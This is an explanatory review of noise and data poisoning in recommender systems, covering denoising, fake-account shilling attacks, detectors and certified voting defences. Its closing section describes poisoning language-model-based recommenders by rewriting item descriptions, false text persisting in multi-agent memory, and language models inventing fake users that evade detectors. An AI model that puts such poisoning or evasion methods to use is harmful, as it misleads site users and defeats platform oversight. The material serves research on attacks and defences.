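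On MovieLens, the learned weights rose with the loss at first, levelled off, and fell steeply for the highest losses. Moderately hard clicks therefore counted for more than easy ones, which partly answers the objection. But the weight depends only on the loss, so a genuine click on a beekeeping item and an accidental tap with the same loss get the same weight. Clicks on a misleading headline can also enter the trusted set if the model learns them early.

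### Comparing the item with the user's history

Information about the item itself can separate two clicks with the same loss. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Aware Denoising*, used a language model to convert the titles of a user's last ten items into one list of numbers and the clicked item's description into another. If *s* is the cosine similarity between the two lists and μ is its average over the training data, the click's weight is

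*w* = 0.4 + 0.6 × σ(5(*s* − μ)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. A click of average similarity gets a weight of 0.70. One with a similarity 0.3 below average gets 0.51, and one 0.3 above gets 0.89.

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. On MovieLens, it was 0.782 with ordinary training, 0.789 with truncation and 0.795 with the new weights. On Amazon books, it was 0.716, 0.723 and 0.731, in the same order.

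The MovieLens gain may have little to do with mistakes. Yang and colleagues kept 575,281 of about a million ratings as positives, exactly the number of four- and five-star ratings in the dataset. The positives therefore already excluded most films that users disliked.

Similarity of meaning also doesn't resolve the objection about rare preferences, because a football fan's first click on beekeeping is as suspect under this method as under a loss-based one. The minimum weight of 0.4 is meant to protect such clicks, and accuracy fell when the researchers set it to zero. Misleading headlines pose the opposite problem. If the fan clicks on a misleading headline about football, the click keeps nearly its full weight because the headline fits the fan's history.

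### Random clicks as a test of robustness

Researchers commonly test these methods by adding random interactions to the training data. Yang and colleagues relabelled random unclicked films as clicks, at noise levels of up to 50%. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) used noise levels of up to 80%. In *RMBRec* (2026), Cai, Cheng and colleagues added up to 50% more links between users and items. In all three studies, the new method withstood the noise better than the methods it was compared with.

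Such a test measures resistance to random noise, which is easier to handle than real mistaken clicks. A randomly chosen item usually has few clicks and is unrelated to the user's history, so either a high loss or a low semantic similarity to that history can reveal it. Real mistakes often involve popular items on subjects the user likes.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that real records can affect a recommender differently from random noise. Their model predicts purchases and also learns from related behaviour, such as views and items added to a cart. It performed well despite random links in data from the shopping site Taobao. On data from another site, TMall, deleting the real add-to-cart records raised the top-ten hit ratio by 22%, from 0.155 to 0.190. Only 0.12% of TMall purchases had a matching add-to-cart record, so treating carts as a sign of buying consistently misled the model.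 The random-link test and the TMall result come from different datasets, so they don't prove that real records and random noise have different effects. Deleting all cart records isn't a general remedy, since it lowered the hit ratio by 31% on Taobao and 38% on a third site, Beibei.

Some newer tests include patterned errors. *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix* (2026) alters 10% to 40% of MovieLens ratings, either at random or by moving each altered rating to the next class. The second rule is consistent but unrealistic because it turns the highest rating into the lowest. *ANCHOR* uses simulated users to generate mistaken interactions with known labels, but these interactions can only be as realistic as the simulation.

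Live trials don't require researchers to invent mistaken clicks. In an online test of the cold-start method, watch time rose by 2.9% and short views fell by 2.0%. These results are better evidence that users were satisfied, but they can't show how much of the change came from handling mistaken clicks.

A fairer offline test would add the same number of false clicks to two copies of a log, scattering them at random in one and concentrating them in the other. To make the concentrated pattern realistic, an experimenter could use Adressa's reading times and distribute the clicks in proportion to the number of very short visits each article received.

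## Recommenders fed by fake users

Anyone who can open accounts on a site can add records to its recommender's training data. People who run fake accounts usually want to promote one item. Each account gives that item a click or a top rating, and rates other items, called fillers, to look like an ordinary user. These records reinforce one another, as clicks on a misleading headline do, but the people running the accounts choose them deliberately.

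In matrix factorisation, a fake user gets an embedding like any other user, and its fillers largely determine that embedding's position. The top rating then pulls the promoted item's embedding towards the fake user's. Suppose ten accounts each pull the item by 0.05. If their fillers place all ten among crime fans, at (1, 0), the pulls add up to 0.5, and the item's score for a crime fan rises by the same amount. If the ten embeddings point in unrelated directions, the pulls typically add up to only about 0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16, in a direction that doesn't match any particular group's taste. Accounts with random fillers still help the item somewhat, because they make it look more popular.

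Fake users hardly change a recommender's average accuracy. In *Towards Robust Recommendation*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added one fake user for every five real ones to a set of film ratings. The average error of NeuMF's predicted ratings rose from 0.754 to 0.756 with random profiles and to 0.762 with profiles from AUSH, an attack that learns to generate them.

### Random, average and optimised profiles

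A random profile rates randomly chosen filler items, with ratings drawn from a bell curve fitted to all ratings on the site. An average profile also uses random filler items, but draws each rating from a curve fitted to that item's own ratings. For an optimised profile, the attacker uses a model of the recommender to find the filler items that would help the promoted item most.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) compared all three with the same number of fake accounts, equal to 1% of the number of real users on the film site FilmTrust. The optimised profiles achieved about ten times the hit ratio of the other two. The hit ratio is the share of real users whose recommendation list contains the promoted item.

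Giving fake users ratings close to each item's average seems to add little to their influence. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that, with 5% fake users, random profiles were more effective than average ones in five of six tests on recommenders that use only ratings. Average profiles may be better at avoiding detection, since some detectors measure how far a user's ratings are from each item's average. The two types of profile differ only in their ratings, so they are identical on click data.

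*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the most detailed comparison. It attacked NeuMF, which used only whether a user had rated an item. Each fake user rated 30 filler items, and the attacker knew the model and all its training data. The table shows the top-ten hit ratio for unpopular items as a percentage, averaged over ten promoted items with 30 training runs each.

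| Data | Fake users | None added | Random fillers | One filler in ten popular | Optimised for simpler model | Optimised for NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.5% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Films | 1% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Films | 3% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Films | 5% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 2.06 |
| Music | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
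| Music | 1% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Music | 3% | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Music | 5% | 0.03 | 1.18 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.61 |

On the film data, 47 optimised fake accounts put the target film on about 19 of 943 users' recommendation lists, compared with about two for 47 random accounts. The optimised accounts were eight times as effective as random ones on the film data, but only 1.4 times as effective on the music data. Profiles optimised for ordinary matrix factorisation did little better than random ones, so the structure of the fake profiles has to fit the model under attack.

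Even the random profiles are only partly random, because they all contain the promoted film. The 47 accounts added 47 records to a film that had fewer than six, while their fillers added an average of less than one record to each of the 1,682 films. A control with truly random noise would also leave the promoted film's inclusion in each profile to chance.

Learned profiles don't outperform random ones on every measure. When Cheng and colleagues attacked LightGCN with 20% fake users, learned profiles from AUSH put the target item in the top ten for 0.34% of users, compared with 0.45% for random profiles. For the top 50, the figures were 51% and 1.4%.

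### IndirectAD and very small attacks

An attack that needs fake accounts equal to 1% of a site's users would take 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (November 2025) tried to reduce that to 1,000 or 500. Promoting an item directly is hard when the target group has little interest in it, so IndirectAD also promotes a second item that suits the group better and has fake users choose both. The recommender learns to associate the two items, and the second item's appeal helps promote the first.

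The attacker had part of the data but didn't know which recommender the site used. Mao and colleagues computed the profiles on WRMF, a matrix factorisation model for clicks, and tested them on WRMF and two autoencoders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The table gives top-20 hit ratios in per cent, with fake users at 0.1%. Each cell lists the results with no fake users, with an earlier method from 2020, and with IndirectAD.

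| Data (fake accounts) | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books (10) | 0 / 0 / 1.14 | 0 / 0 / 0.76 | 0 / 0.10 / 0.76 |
| Amazon arts (9) | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.73 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.06 / 0.78 |
| Steam games (15) | 0 / 0.12 / 0.83 | 0 / 0 / 0.94 | 0 / 0.12 / 0.94 |
| MovieLens films (3) | 5.36 / 5.57 / 6.51 | 5.78 / 5.36 / 6.20 | 6.41 / 6.41 / 6.72 |

At 0.05%, or five accounts, IndirectAD still reached 0.38% on books with WRMF, and the earlier method reached zero.

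These effects are small. The percentages for books are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests that the target group had about 1,050 people and that ten fake accounts put the book on about 12 lists. The group also had similar tastes. When the target was a random third of all users instead, the hit ratio for WRMF fell to 0.40% with ten fake accounts and 0.01% with five. The MovieLens gains may be due to chance, since two sets of results with no fake users differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

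The advantage over the earlier method is also uncertain. In a later test by Mao and colleagues, again on books with WRMF and randomly chosen target users, the earlier method scored 0.31% rather than zero, and IndirectAD scored 0.74%. With five accounts, the scores were 0.15% and 0.19%, and the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs.

An earlier attack also worked with fewer than 1% fake users. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) raised a hit ratio on Yelp from 0.15% to 6.4% with 0.3% fake users, though its attacker knew everything about the recommender.

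### Detecting suspicious accounts

Detectors look for patterns such as ratings far from the average or groups of accounts that resemble one another too closely. The 2020 Yelp study trained a classifier on six such features, using 800 real users and 800 fake ones. The fake users came from the same attack that the classifier had to detect, which gave the defender an unusual advantage. The study then removed every flagged account and retrained the recommender. The table gives hit ratios in per cent before and after removal. The comparison attack was also optimised, but its fillers were random.

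| Fake users | Optimised fillers | Random fillers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.6 → 4.7 | 16.2 → 0.6 |
| 1% | 44.2 → 18.3 | 41.6 → 11.4 |
| 3% | 54.3 → 39.7 | 49.2 → 33.0 |

Removing detected fake users reduced the effect of the optimised attack by four-fifths at an attack size of 0.5%, but by only about a quarter at 3%, because enough fake users went undetected for the attack to work. Optimised fillers gave a modest advantage before removal and, in the smallest attack, an almost eightfold advantage afterwards. Much of their value therefore came from helping fake users avoid detection.

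Detectors also remove real users. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the real accounts. It removes 900 fake accounts and 1,980 real ones. Cheng and colleagues warn that such mistakes can significantly damage the recommender trained on the remaining data.

Fake users are even harder to detect when there are very few of them. Mao and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual combinations of items in a profile, and its AUC against IndirectAD on books was 0.72. On average, 28% of real users therefore looked more suspicious than a given fake one. Among 21,965 users, that means checking about 6,150 people to find ten fake accounts. When only 30% of the fake users chose both items, the AUC fell to 0.61 and the hit ratio fell from 0.74% to 0.40%.

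An established detector, which spreads suspicion scores through the network of users and items, had an AUC of at most 0.22. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the detector tended to rate fake users as more normal than real ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but a defender who didn't already know which accounts were fake would have had no reason to do that.

Newer attacks try to make fake users realistic. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate fake users that are meant to promote an item while behaving like real ones. It is hard to say how well any detector would work against actual fraud because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, researchers lack data on real fraudulent users and test on fakes they made themselves.

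### Adversarial training against poisoning

Full adversarial training would find the fake users that most harm the current recommender and train it to withstand them. This is much harder than for images because a fake user has no effect until the model trains on its records, so evaluating each candidate profile requires at least some retraining.

Methods such as Adversarial Personalized Ranking avoid this drawback by perturbing embeddings instead. But a limit on embedding noise does not correspond to any particular number of fake accounts. The embedding of a popular film with 500 records may barely move when 47 more arrive, while that of a film with five records can move much further than the noise used in training. Attackers also most want to promote unpopular items. This may be why the method had mixed results against fake accounts in earlier tests. Mao and colleagues suggest it as a possible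 remedy for IndirectAD but did not test it.

### Votes over random groups of users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that holds whatever ratings the fake users give. It trains many recommenders, each on a random subset of users, and combines their recommendations by vote. A fake account can affect only the models whose subset includes it. Randomized smoothing also uses a vote, but over predictions for noisy copies of one input.

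Suppose 1,000 models are each trained on a random subset containing a tenth of all users, and each votes for one film to recommend to Ana. Film A gets 400 votes, B 300, C 150, D 100 and E 50, so the system shows her A and B. One fake account is in about 100 of the subsets and can change about 100 votes. If all of them move from B to C, then C beats B by 250 to 200. Two films would have to overtake A to remove it, but A keeps at least 300 votes and C can't get more than 250, so one fake account can't replace both recommendations. Three fake accounts reach about 271 subsets, which is enough to replace both.

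For each user, PORE calculates a number *r* such that at least *r* of the *N* recommended items stay on the list if an attacker adds at most *e* fake accounts. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and every fake user rates every item. In the main test on 943 MovieLens users, Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 models on 200 users each and recommended ten films to each user. Because the models' vote shares are estimated, there is at most a 0.1% chance that *r* is wrong for even one user.

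At these settings, the theorem guarantees none of the ten recommendations against 11 fake accounts, or 1.2% of the users. About 92.5% of the models that can vote on a given user's list would have a fake user in their subset, and those models could split their votes among ten other films, giving each 9.25%. A film that won every vote from the remaining models would have only 7.5%. Smaller subsets would extend the guarantee, but each model would learn from fewer people.

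Voting caused little loss of accuracy when there was no attack. With slightly larger subsets of 300, the share of the ten recommendations that users had rated was 33.3%, compared with 33.1% for a single model of the same kind. Voting takes a lot of computation, though, and Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 models for the dataset of ten million ratings.

A more basic gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't prevent fake users from promoting an item. Even if nine of ten recommendations are safe for every user, the promoted item can still take the tenth place on every list. Jia and colleagues leave a limit on promotion to future work. Their calculation also needs a clean set of ratings, which a site that already has fake users may not have.

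### When a language model reads the text

Some recommenders now use a language model to read item descriptions and reviews, so a seller can influence the ranking by changing a description, without creating fake accounts. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), such changes take little effort, need no knowledge of the model's internals, and can work on several recommenders at once. The size of the perturbation is how much of the wording changes. One attack in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) alters at most 10% of a film's description.

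Altered text and fake interactions can strengthen each other. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) found that most of the existing text attacks it tested worked better with random fake interactions added. Its own combined attack raised the top-ten hit ratio for beauty products almost fourfold, but only from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about one user in 9,500 to one in 2,500.

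Reading reviews doesn't necessarily make a recommender easier to mislead. The 2025 user-simulation study used a language model to invent fake users with consistent tastes and write their ratings and reviews. On Amazon books, with 5% fake users, these profiles reached 18.9% of top-ten lists in a matrix factorisation model that used only ratings, while random profiles reached 10.0%. In a model that also read reviews, they reached 1.1%, while random profiles with machine-written reviews reached 0.5%. The two recommenders also differ in other ways, so the reviews may not explain the gap.

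Recommenders built from interacting agents may keep false text longer. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe how a false description can stay in one agent's memory and spread to others.

A language model can also help to find fake users, because it can assess whether a person might plausibly have chosen a set of items. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out suspicious users with behavioural checks that take little compute, then uses a language model to examine whether the items in each profile make sense together. The paper reports good results on six kinds of attack and on kinds that were new to the detector. LoRec, which Wang and colleagues describe, uses a language model to rate how suspicious each user looks and gives suspicious users less weight in training. This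 should do less harm than deleting them when the suspicion is wrong.

Profiles written by a language model are harder to detect. The user-simulation attack uses its own model to judge whether each invented person would like the promoted item, and replaces those who would not. Its fake users have therefore already passed a check much like the auditor's. Two existing detectors did worse on these profiles than on any others in the study, though most such detectors examine ratings rather than meaning.

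Wang and colleagues also describe detectors that look for signs that a language model has rewritten an item's description. Honest sellers use language models to write descriptions too, so machine-written text is weak evidence of fraud.
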